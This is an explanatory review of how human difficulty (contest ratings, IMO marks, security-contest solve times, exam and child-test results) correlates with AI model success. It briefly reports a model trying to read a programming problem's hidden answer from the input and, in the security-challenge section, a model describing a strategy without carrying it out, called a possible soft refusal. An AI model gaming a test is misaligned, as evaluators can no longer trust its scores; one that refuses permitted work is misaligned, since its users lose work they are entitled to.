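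Contest organisers may also be weakening the correlation between human difficulty and model success in newer contests by choosing problems that models are bad at. Over successive contests, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that organisers had begun choosing such problems to stop contestants from cheating with models.

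Models have since improved a lot. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 2176 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, at 2887. These are overall ratings, but the rating formula gives a rough estimate of success at each difficulty level.

| Problem rating | o4-mini-high (2116) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2887) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 97% | over 99% |
| 2000 | 66% | 99% |
| 2500 | 10% | 90% |
| 3000 | 1% | 34% |
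| 3500 | under 1% | 3% |

The real decline in success rate is probably more gradual if Gemini 3.1 Pro is as uneven across problem types as the 2025 models were. Still, a rating of 2887 is hard to reach without solving some problems rated near 3000, where every model in the original study failed.

### Six olympiad problems in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, each worth 7 points. Usually two are easy, two medium and two hard by the event's standards. The IMO's *Results* list 630 contestants for 2025, who together earned 43.8% of the available points.

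Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tested an experimental model on the 2025 IMO problems. Both models solved the first five and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, the cut-off for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares these results with difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. His scale, set out in *MOHS hardness*, goes up in steps of five, and a problem rated 15 is about the easiest that would suit a medium slot. The table also gives the mean marks of South Africa, a mid-ranking team, from the IMO's official scores.

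| 2025 problem | Chen's rating | South African team's mean (out of 7) | Google and OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.0 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.2 | 0 |

The correlation between Chen's ratings and the models' marks is −0.90, as strong as the one on METR's tasks, but it depends on a single failure, on the hardest problem. If the models had missed only problem 1 instead, the correlation would have been +0.53. A model that misses one of the six problems at random has a one in six chance of missing the hardest.

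The choice of human measure also matters. Problems 4 and 5 have the same rating, yet the South African team averaged 6.7 on one and 2.0 on the other. Six students from one country can't show that the rating is wrong, but marks and expert ratings could rank the middle problems differently.

The models publicly available at the time scored below 40%, according to *MathArena* (2025), and their results matched the order of difficulty for people less well. None of them solved problem 1, the easiest for people, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, given four tries, solved problem 3, which Chen rated the hardest of the first five.

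Epoch AI attributes the trouble with problem 1, which involves covering a triangle of points with lines, to geometry. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this step. Problem 3 can be solved by substituting the obvious numbers and following the consequences, which language models had been good at for some time.

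The difficulty of the 2025 problems was also badly spread for measuring progress. Five were rated 25 or less and the sixth was rated 50, so the gold medals placed the new models' ability somewhere between 25 and 50. That range includes most of the hard problems at a typical IMO. Google's specialised system AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024.

### Six more problems in 2026

By 2026 some models could solve every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* is more useful for comparing difficulty because it gives eight models' marks on each problem. Total scores range from 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 16 for the small model Qwen 3.6 35B, which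 matches the median for human contestants.

For a human comparison, the IMO publishes the marks of every contestant in the teams from China (first), the United States (second) and South Africa (57th). The UK marks are from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Score out of 7 in 2026 | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, mean | 7.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
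| United States, mean | 7.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| United Kingdom, mean | 7.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| South Africa, mean | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| These 24 contestants, mean | 6.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| All contestants, median | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Eight models, mean | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Problems 1, 4 and 5 were the easiest for all four teams and for the models. A random ordering would put the same three problems at the top one time in twenty. The correlation between the 24 contestants' means and the models' means is 0.97.

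The correlation is this high mainly because the problems fall into two widely separated groups. Within the harder group, the contestants did worst on problem 3 and the models on problem 6, but the differences are too small to mean much. Averaging also hides individual models' departures from the pattern. Qwen 3.6, for example, got 2 of 7 points on problem 4, while the median contestant got all 7.

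Cline's figures have weaknesses too. Cline, which makes a coding tool, ran the test to publicise how cheaply a model could win gold. It took each model's best mark on each problem from several attempts, and other AI models did the marking. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* objects to the informal marking of some AI solutions in 2025, explaining that official marking relies on confidential schemes and long discussion between coordinators. Time pressure also affects only the human contestants, so someone who spends four hours on problem 2 will score badly on problem 3, however hard it is.

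The six problems in an IMO can show that a model can solve something most contestants can't, and they can reveal a large gap in its success rates between easy and hard problems. They are far too few to measure a moderate correlation. If six problems gave a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.9. They also can't show which types of problem are hard for models, because a typical IMO has only one or two of each type.

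### First-solve times in security

In a security contest called "capture the flag", teams find and exploit weaknesses in a program or website to obtain a secret string of text, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 challenges from four such contests and measures the difficulty of each by how long the first team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

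Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, each with one attempt per challenge. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5%. Between them, the models solved 73% of the challenges with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes and none with longer times. They conclude that first-solve time is a strong indicator of difficulty for models.

The test's design may have sharpened the cut-off. Each agent could see only its last three actions and take only 15, so a challenge that needed 40 commands was out of reach even if every step was easy. When Zhang and colleagues split the challenges into guided steps, each with its own allowance of actions, GPT-4o solved one with a first-solve time of 52 minutes. With three attempts and a better connection to the terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one with a first-solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes. The guidance also made the challenges easier, so the effect of the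 action limit is unclear from these results.

The results also can't show whether first-solve time matters beyond 11 minutes, because the 2024 models failed every challenge with a longer time. Those longer times make up about three-quarters of the range on a logarithmic scale.

First-solve time is also an unusual measure of human difficulty, because it records the fastest team's time instead of a typical team's. A first-solve time of 11 minutes therefore doesn't mean that a typical professional would need 11 minutes. The time also gets shorter as more teams enter. If teams' solve times on a challenge followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours, the first of 10 teams would finish after an hour on average, and the first of 100 after six minutes. Zhang and colleagues warn that times from different contests are hard to compare.

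Later evidence suggests a looser relation. BRIDGE uses model results to predict times for Cybench, and its predictions correlate with first-solve times at only about 0.67. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) breaks down success on Cybench by first-solve time and notes that the difficulty labels do not always reflect how models perform. The open models it tested were fairly weak, solving 17% to 27% of the challenges with ten attempts at each.

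Scoring the best of ten attempts also hides differences in difficulty. A model that solves a challenge in 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.7^10), so that challenge looks almost as easy as one it always solves. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) instead averages three runs on each of 39 Cybench challenges, which preserves more of these differences.

### What saturation does to the correlation

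How much saturation weakens the correlation depends on how many failures remain. In a hypothetical contest, three models each attempt 100 problems once, with 25 problems at each of four levels of human difficulty.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Item-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 8% | 0% | 0% | −0.44 |
| Middling | 96% | 80% | 44% | 12% | −0.65 |
| Near-perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | −0.19 |

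The near-perfect model fails only two of the 100 problems, both at the hardest level. Two failures could not match human difficulty more closely, but the correlation is only −0.19. If both failures were at level 1, the correlation would be +0.19, and two failures can't produce a value outside this range. The weak model fails every problem at levels 3 and 4, so its results don't show which of the two levels is harder for it.

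Grouping problems by difficulty level makes even this weak evidence look stronger. The near-perfect model's average success at the four levels has a correlation of −0.77 with difficulty level, but moving its two failures to level 1 would change this to +0.77. For a strong model, the number of failures is therefore worth checking before the correlation.

The top models' scores are also high and close together on the older LiveCodeBench, which has easier problems than LiveCodeBench Pro. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard*, now archived, the top 11 models all score between 87.8% and 90.5%. At the 2026 IMO, GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score, so its results can't be correlated with problem difficulty. Claude Fable 5 lost one point, on problem 3, where the 24 contestants did worst, but a stricter or more lenient marker could have changed that result.

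One possible explanation for a weak correlation at this stage is that human difficulty still matters as much as ever, but the test has no problems hard enough to show this. By the rating formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would solve over 99% of problems rated 1500 and 99% of those rated 2000, so human difficulty would barely predict its success in that range. Between ratings of 2500 and 3500, its predicted success rate falls from 90% to 3%, so the correlation would be strong again.

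The remaining failures may instead have causes unrelated to human difficulty. Some may come from a specific weakness, such as trouble with the geometry of problem 1 in 2025. On one interactive programming problem, o3-mini-high tried to read the hidden answer from the input instead of working it out. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a strategy for a security challenge without carrying it out, and treats this as a possible "soft refusal". Errors in test data or marking can also lower a model's score on easy and hard problems alike. Failures on hard problems outnumber these cases while a model fails often, but these cases can make up most of the remaining failures once it solves nearly all the hard problems.

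Harder problems can help to separate the two explanations, as can repeated runs, which show whether a failure was bad luck. The time or cost of a solution may also keep varying after success rates level off. In 2024 AlphaProof solved one IMO problem within minutes and took up to three days on others, but its correct solutions all received the same marks.

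## Exam questions and cognitive tests taken by people and models

Exams and psychological tests measure what ordinary students and children find hard, often with hundreds of people answering each question, whereas contests attract people who have trained for them. But exam boards write most of their questions for students of similar ability, so the questions cover a narrow range of difficulty, which lowers any correlation with model success. Correlations across individual exam questions are mostly between 0 and 0.6. They can be much higher when researchers compare whole subjects or types of task, but those comparisons have only four to seven data points.

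### Reading, history and economics

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 open models on 1,053 multiple-choice items. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what schoolchildren know, supplied 549 items on reading, history and economics. The other 504 were reading questions from Cambridge exams for learners of English. For every item, the researchers knew what share of students had chosen each option.

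A model assigns a probability to each option before it answers. Säuberli and colleagues compared the probability of the correct option with the share of students who chose it. They presented each item to the models four times with the options in different positions, because the order affects models' answers. Large models put nearly all their probability on one option, so they also flattened the probabilities to match the spread of the students' answers. They fitted this adjustment on the same items they used for the evaluation, so the results are a best case.

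The correlation was strongest on the Cambridge questions at level B1 (intermediate), ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models. A correlation of 0.56 means that in about 69% of random pairs of questions, the one that students find harder is also harder for the model. On the NAEP items, most of the statistically significant correlations came from reading and eighth-grade history. The correlation was significantly negative on some fourth-grade history items, meaning that models tended to be more confident on the items that children found harder.

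Noise in the student data explains little of this, since students' actual NAEP results correlate at close to 1 with those IRT predicts. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that models may be more like people in understanding a passage than in recalling facts. History and economics items also contain more images, which the models received only as written descriptions, and this may have made some items harder for them.

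Students and models also choose different wrong answers. Exam writers include wrong options that tempt students, but models rarely choose the same ones. The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that gives the correct option the same probability on every item and splits the rest equally among the wrong ones. Only a few very large models matched the students' answers significantly better than this rule, and only at level B1.

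### Which items models fail

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models fail the items that students fail, and whether models can predict which items students will fail. These questions are easy to confuse, but an experienced teacher can answer every question on a test correctly and still know which ones the class will miss.

Li and colleagues gave 21 models four sets of questions to see which items models fail. One came from the USMLE, the US licensing exam for doctors, and more than 300 medical students answered each of its items. Another came from the Cambridge reading exams, and two came from the SAT, a US college admission test whose items are labeled easy, medium or hard. They then used the Rasch formula to estimate each item's difficulty from the models' right and wrong answers.

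| Exam | Items | Spearman's correlation between student and model difficulty | Share of the hardest third for students that at least 90% of models solved | Same share for the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing (USMLE) | 667 | 0.13 | 70% | 78% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22% | 42% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 26% | 56% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32% | 66% |

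The last column is an estimate from the overall shares. If two items are picked at random, the one that is harder for students is also harder for models about 63% of the time in SAT mathematics, but only about 54% of the time on the medical exam.

Saturation partly explains the low correlation on the medical exam. When every model attempts every item, the Rasch formula ranks the items by how many models solved them. At least 19 of the 21 models solved 76% of the medical items, so many items are tied or nearly tied. But ties alone can't bring Spearman's correlation down to 0.13. If all of these items were tied and the rest matched the students' order perfectly, it would still be √(1 − 0.756³), or about 0.75. Luck contributes too, because an item that two models missed may be no harder than one that none missed. A more basic reason, shown in the table, is that models solved the items students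 found hardest almost as often as the others.

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the many items that are hard for students but easy for models. On every exam, most models failed no more than 1.3% of the items in the easiest third for students. Even Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, got 71% of the medical items right, compared with 23% of the SAT mathematics items.

### Which items models expect students to fail

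For the prediction question, each model saw an item with its correct answer and estimated how hard students would find it. The correlation between a model's estimates and the students' results averaged 0.13 on the medical items, 0.30 on the Cambridge items, 0.29 in SAT reading and writing, and 0.41 in SAT mathematics. GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 0.44 over the four exams, while the more capable GPT-5 averaged 0.34. Both averages were higher than the professors' best correlation of 0.24 in Zotos and colleagues' study, which used different exams.

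Li and colleagues conclude that the models' failures match student difficulty even less well than the models' predictions do. Their averages don't clearly support this, because on all four exams the correlation based on failures is within 0.03 of the average correlation for predictions. Predictions match student difficulty clearly better than failures do only when they come from the stronger predictors, such as GPT-4.1.

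A model's predictions of difficulty are also only weakly related to its own failures. Given one item they had answered wrong and one they had answered right, the models rated the first as harder 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 did so 67% of the time.

Telling a model to act as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, averaging a model's difficulty estimates over several such roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to less noise, not to successful imitation of students.

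Later work also found that newer models can be worse at predicting difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 made the best predictions on a large reading and writing test, with a weighted kappa of 0.578, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that ten models also systematically underestimated difficulty on 1,031 items from a Brazilian exam.

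Underestimating every item's difficulty by the same amount doesn't change the order of the items, so it doesn't lower a rank correlation. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazil's national exam, therefore treats the order of the items and their absolute difficulty separately.

### Brazil's national exam

The Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio (ENEM), which Brazilian universities use for admissions, has 45 questions each in mathematics, natural sciences, human sciences and languages. Brazil's education authority uses candidates' answers to estimate each question's difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto used these official values to score ten models on 358 questions from 2022 and 2023. They compared the models with 665,421 candidates, who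 averaged 39.8%.

Mathematics was the hardest subject for both candidates and models, and human sciences were easier for both. The ten models' published scores average 54% in mathematics, 74% in natural sciences, 87% in languages and 89% in human sciences. Nine of the ten did worst in mathematics. But this comparison covers only four subjects, and Taschetto and Fileto don't report a correlation across individual questions.

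Subject also mattered far more for some models than for others. GPT-4o scored 96% in human sciences but only 30% in mathematics, below the candidates' average of 34%. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason step by step before answering, scored 100% in human sciences and 84% in mathematics.

Scoring models with the human item parameters assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty for models and humans, which is in doubt. When this assumption fails, the scores become hard to interpret. For example, o1 and o3-mini both answered 97.8% of the human sciences questions correctly, but their ability scores were half a standard deviation apart (1.96 and 2.46). The formula generally penalises mistakes on easy questions more, so the scores differ because the models missed different questions. If o1 missed one that was easy for Brazilian teenagers but hard for models, its lower score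 is weak evidence about its general ability.

### Children and models on six kinds of task

Tan and colleagues compared 22 image-reading models with children on much more varied items. The six tasks were mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, theory of mind (working out what the characters in a story believe or feel), mental rotation, and matrix reasoning (choosing the missing part of a visual pattern). Each model attempted every item at least ten times.

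Across the six tasks, larger and more accurate models generally agreed more with the children. The remaining gap between the best commercial models and the noise ceiling came mainly from models doing very well at vocabulary and very badly at mental rotation. All of them scored close to 50% on mental rotation, the chance level for its two-option items.

With only six tasks, a change in one score can alter the correlation a lot, and small models' scores depend heavily on the prompt. The smallest Qwen model scored from 48% to 84% in vocabulary and from 28% to 57% in mathematics, depending on the prompt. Tan and colleagues used one standard prompt for all models to keep the comparison fair, but a different prompt could change how the tasks rank by a small model's scores.

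The correlations within tasks are small partly because models and children find different kinds of item hard. In mathematics, the hardest items for models involved counting objects in a picture, while children struggled with multiplication. In theory of mind, difficulty for children depended on whether a question concerned the facts, a character's emotions or a character's mistaken belief, but models did about equally well on all three.

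Models' answers can resemble those of children with similar overall ability. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models' answers were most similar to those of the lowest-scoring children, and larger models' answers were most similar to those of higher-scoring children. Comparing the models with children of all abilities together would obscure this pattern.

### How tasks can agree when items don't

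Human difficulty and model success can correlate strongly across tasks even if they correlate weakly within each task. The table shows hypothetical success rates for three tasks with four items each.

| Task | Group | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Children | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Vocabulary | Model | 80% | 85% | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
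| Sentences | Children | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Sentences | Model | 70% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 62.5% |
| Patterns | Children | 45% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Patterns | Model | 30% | 35% | 40% | 25% | 32.5% |

The correlation between the children's and the model's averages for the three tasks is 0.99. Within each task, the correlation over the four items is only 0.2. Pooling all 12 items across tasks gives a correlation of 0.94.

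For two items from different tasks, such as vocabulary and patterns, the one that is harder for children is always harder for the model. For two items from the same task, this is true only half the time, so the children's results predict which of two vocabulary items the model will miss no better than chance.

The pooled correlation depends on how much of the variation in difficulty lies between tasks. If this share, b, is the same for children and models, then

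pooled r = b × (r between tasks) + (1 − b) × (r within tasks)

In the example, b is 0.93 because the tasks differ far more than the items within them. If the tasks were closer in difficulty and b were 0.3, the pooled correlation would drop to about 0.44, even if agreement between tasks and within them stayed the same.

Exam studies usually measure correlations within a subject, and sometimes within a school grade, so their figures are more comparable to correlations within a single task than to correlations pooled across tasks.

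### Seven types of difficult sentence

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of people and OpenAI's o4-mini. This is one of the highest correlations in this area of research, but it is based on averages for seven types of sentence rather than results for individual sentences.

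Four of the seven types are garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, many people think the man hunted the deer. The other three types contain nested clauses, several negations or two easily confused nouns. Each participant read one sentence, a word at a time, and had five seconds to answer a question about it. Ten people answered each question. Most of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have done better than the participants, who were right only 28% of the time on average across the seven types.

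Seven types can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and 17 of these orders would have a correlation of at least 0.93 with the human order. A model that ordered the types at random would therefore reach 0.93 about once in 300 tries. But Amouyal and colleagues tested 31 models, and the chance that at least one of 31 random orders would reach 0.93 is about 10%. Their finding that agreement tends to rise with model size is better evidence than the highest correlation, because it doesn't depend on one model.

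The order also doesn't show how much accuracy differs between types of sentence. People were right 26% of the time on garden-path sentences and 32% on the others. GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, scored 47% on garden-path sentences and 94% on the others. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the other types mostly strain working memory, which models have more of, whereas garden-path sentences require the reader to discard a wrong interpretation.

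### Obfuscated code and reasoning training

Obfuscation makes a program harder to read without changing what it does, for example by replacing meaningful names or scrambling the order of the code. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, used results from 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of short functions. Each of the 20 functions had five versions, which gave 100 items for comparing models and students. The students' accuracy fell from 40% on the original code to 31% on the most obfuscated version.

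| Model | Trained to reason | Spearman's correlation with students | Accuracy across the five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | Yes | 0.47 | 3–6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | Yes | 0.37 | 52–64% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Yes | 0.36 | 33–45% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Yes | 0.30 | 5–6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | No | 0.10 | 9–13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.08 | 12–23% |
| CodeLlama 7B | No | 0.02 | 10–13% |

The results of all four reasoning models correlated significantly with the students' results, and those of the other models did not. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation and the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy is an average over 21 prompts, many of which may not have suited it. With a plain request it solved none of the items, but with a worked example and an instruction to go through the code line by line, it solved between 15% and 65% of the items in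 each version.

The true correlations may be higher than these. The students' published percentages imply about 600 answers, or six per item. With so few answers, chance typically shifts an item's solve rate by nearly 20 percentage points, and this noise weakens the measured correlation for every model.

However, some of the correlation between student and model success rates may come from the difference between programming languages. Half the functions were in Python and half in JavaScript. Students did better in Python on the obfuscated versions, and the reasoning models mostly did too, while DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama did slightly better in JavaScript. The reasoning models' success rates could therefore correlate with the students' because both were higher in Python, even if different functions within each language were hard for each group. Separate correlations for each language would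 test this, but Le and colleagues report only the combined ones.

The reasoning models also differ from the others in age, developer and the rest of their training. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers would need to compare a model before and after that training on the same items.

### Whether stronger models agree more with people

The evidence on model size is mixed. Säuberli and colleagues found no clear effect among models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues found that larger models agreed more with children, but the increase was clear only between tasks and slight within them. In Amouyal and colleagues' study, agreement rose with size among the open models, but the most accurate models didn't agree most with people. The rank correlation with people, calculated from the published scores, is 0.75 for o3 and 0.68 for GPT-5 at low reasoning effort,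 compared with 0.93 for o4-mini.

Models can fail to show the human pattern of difficulty because they are too weak or too strong. Amouyal and colleagues paired each difficult sentence with an easier version and checked whether models, like people, did better on the easier one. For sentences with two easily confused nouns, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models did. The two smallest Qwen models were too weak to do better on the easier version, and the two largest did equally well on both. With extended reasoning turned on, the 4-billion and 8-billion models no longer did better on the easier version, apparently because they became too good at the difficult sentences.

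The gap between easy and hard items can shrink without human difficulty mattering less, as the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* illustrate. Solvers see three clues and have to find the one word that fits them all. The table compares models' success on the 43 items that none of three people solved with their success on the 57 that all three solved. The odds ratio divides the odds of success on the items that everyone solved by the odds on the items that nobody solved.

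| Model | Nobody solved | Everyone solved | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 Instruct | 4.3% | 10.5% | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 55.8% | 34.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 78.9% | 47.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 34.9% | 72.2% | 37.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 63.2% | 93.3% | 30.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 87.4% | 40.9 | 8.0 |
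| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 95.3% | 22.8 | 7.7 |

The gap is small for the weakest model, widest for GPT-4.1 and much narrower for Sol with maximum reasoning. But the odds ratio is about 8 for both GPT-4.1 and Sol. By that measure, human difficulty matters equally for both models, and the gap is narrower for Sol only because its success rate on the easier items can't go much higher. On these puzzles, agreement with people rises with capability at first and then levels off. The groups of items are small, so the differences between ratios near 8 aren't meaningful, but the contrast with the weakest models is probably real.

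Compared with no reasoning, maximum reasoning greatly improved the accuracy of both Luna and Sol, but it raised Luna's odds ratio from 4.8 to 8.1 and left Sol's about the same. Reasoning may bring a model closer to the human order of difficulty when the model is failing for reasons that people don't share, such as answering before it has checked a word against all three clues. Once those failures are gone, more reasoning would make the model more accurate without making it agree more with people.

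## Human difficulty labels against difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Exam studies have good data on people but results from at most a few dozen models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues at Brown and Harvard estimated the difficulty of each item from the answers of thousands of models and compared it with human measures such as school grade. Most of the correlations were weak. But none of the human measures records how people did on the items, so the result is weaker evidence of a difference between people and models than it seems.

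### Ranking items from a public leaderboard

The answers come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a website that tested openly available models on a common set of benchmarks. Running thousands of models again would have cost too much, so Kordi and colleagues downloaded the leaderboard's results for six datasets. These results include almost 100 million graded answers if every listed model attempted every item. The researchers fitted the Rasch formula to each dataset separately, sorted the items by estimated difficulty and divided them into ten groups of equal size.

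They also tried versions of IRT with more parameters, but these gave odd results. The most complex version gives each item a ceiling, the highest success rate that even a perfect model could reach. When every model fails an item, a ceiling near zero explains the failures as well as high difficulty does, and the software placed such items near the middle of the difficulty scale. The Rasch formula has no ceiling, so it rates them as very hard.

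Estimates from a random quarter of the models gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a Spearman's correlation of at least 0.998. Two Qwen3 models outside the set did steadily worse from the easiest group to the hardest. Wrong answer keys explain little of the difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found five such errors in the hardest group of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which is less than 4% of the group.

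### School grade, reasoning steps and answer length

The table gives the correlations that Kordi and colleagues report for each dataset, either as numbers or in words. Most of the other correlations lie between −0.3 and 0.3.

| Dataset | Items | Models | Spearman's correlation with model-derived difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 5,611 | Weak but positive for every measure |
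| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 5,870 | Reasoning steps 0.49 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,324 | 4,437 | Answer length 0.56, reasoning steps −0.08 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 5,250 | 4,354 | Question length 0.42 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 12,032 | 4,359 | Answer length −0.28, school level minimal |
| MuSR (questions about long stories) | 756 | 4,433 | Answer length −0.13 |

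ARC has the widest range of human difficulty measures, including school grade, an expert rating from 1 to 3, and two scales for the kind of thinking a question requires, starting with simple recall.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that difficulty for models differs from what people consider hard. But school grade mainly shows when pupils learn a topic, not how many get a question right. One high-school statistics question in the hardest group asks for the smallest poll with a margin of error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The calculation gives 1,536.64, and the options include 1,536 and 1,537. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong, and many students would probably round the wrong way too.

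Length is an even poorer guide. In a multiple-choice test, the answer's length is just the length of one option. The human measures don't consistently correlate with one another either, so they can't all be good measures of human difficulty.

The MATH items all come from the hardest of that dataset's five levels, which narrows the range of difficulty and makes it impossible to compare the levels with estimated difficulty. Coarse labels are less of a problem, because a label with only two levels, each covering half the items, could still reach a correlation of 0.87.

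The way the leaderboard scored ARC may also have distorted the ranking. *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging* (Borchmann, 2025) argues that the harder part of ARC looks hard for models mainly because the usual test setup prevents them from comparing the answer options. The leaderboard probably used this setup. One third-grade question in the hardest group is about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The correct answer is that the ball speeds up, but another option is that it keeps the same speed and direction. A model can choose correctly more easily when it sees both options.

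An older study has much better human data. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) used answers to the same items from 1,000 online workers and 1,000 small neural networks. They varied the networks' ability by training them on different amounts of data and corrupting some of the labels. They then fitted the Rasch formula separately to each set of answers.

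| Task | Simpler networks | More complex networks | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Is a phrase from a film review positive? | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

The two halves of the human sample agree almost perfectly, so noise in the human data can't explain the moderate correlations with the networks. Although these networks were far weaker than current models, the correlations are similar to or higher than the 0.13 to 0.39 that Li and colleagues found between students and 21 language models. When human difficulty is measured by performance, people and models usually agree moderately on which items are hard.

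### Training on one group and testing on the others

Kordi and colleagues also tested whether training a model on items of one difficulty improves its accuracy on items of another. If it does, developers could train on easy examples, which take less effort to collect. The researchers trained each of seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on a single group of items and measured how its accuracy changed on the other nine groups.

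Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy items, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. On BBH, models trained on the hardest tenth did worse on easy items than with no training. Accuracy on ARC hardly changed, whichever group the models trained on. Training on GSM8K helped the Qwen models moderately but mostly didn't help the Llama models.

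Similar difficulty may not be the only reason that training on one group helps with neighbouring groups. BBH contains many kinds of puzzle, and if one kind is mostly easy and another mostly hard, the easy and hard groups will also differ in content. Training on hard puzzles could then fail to help with easy ones because they are different kinds of puzzle.

Some of the groups are also very small, with 117 items in a tenth of ARC and about 76 in a tenth of MuSR. The style of the training text also affects the results. Training on MATH's own solutions made every model worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions written by models.

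### Earlier studies of easy training data

Almost two years earlier, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They wanted to know how to train models on problems too hard for people to label reliably, and they defined easy and hard mainly by human measures. On ARC, for example, questions from grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and those from grade 8 as hard. On GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones at least six.

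They measured how much of the benefit of training on hard items a model could get from easy ones:

share recovered = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

Suppose a model scores 50% on hard test items without training, 60% after training on hard items and 58% after training on easy ones. The easy items then recover 80% of the benefit of training on hard items. In most of Hase and colleagues' experiments, this share was between 70% and 100%. They suggest that training on easy examples works so well because it brings out knowledge the model already has.

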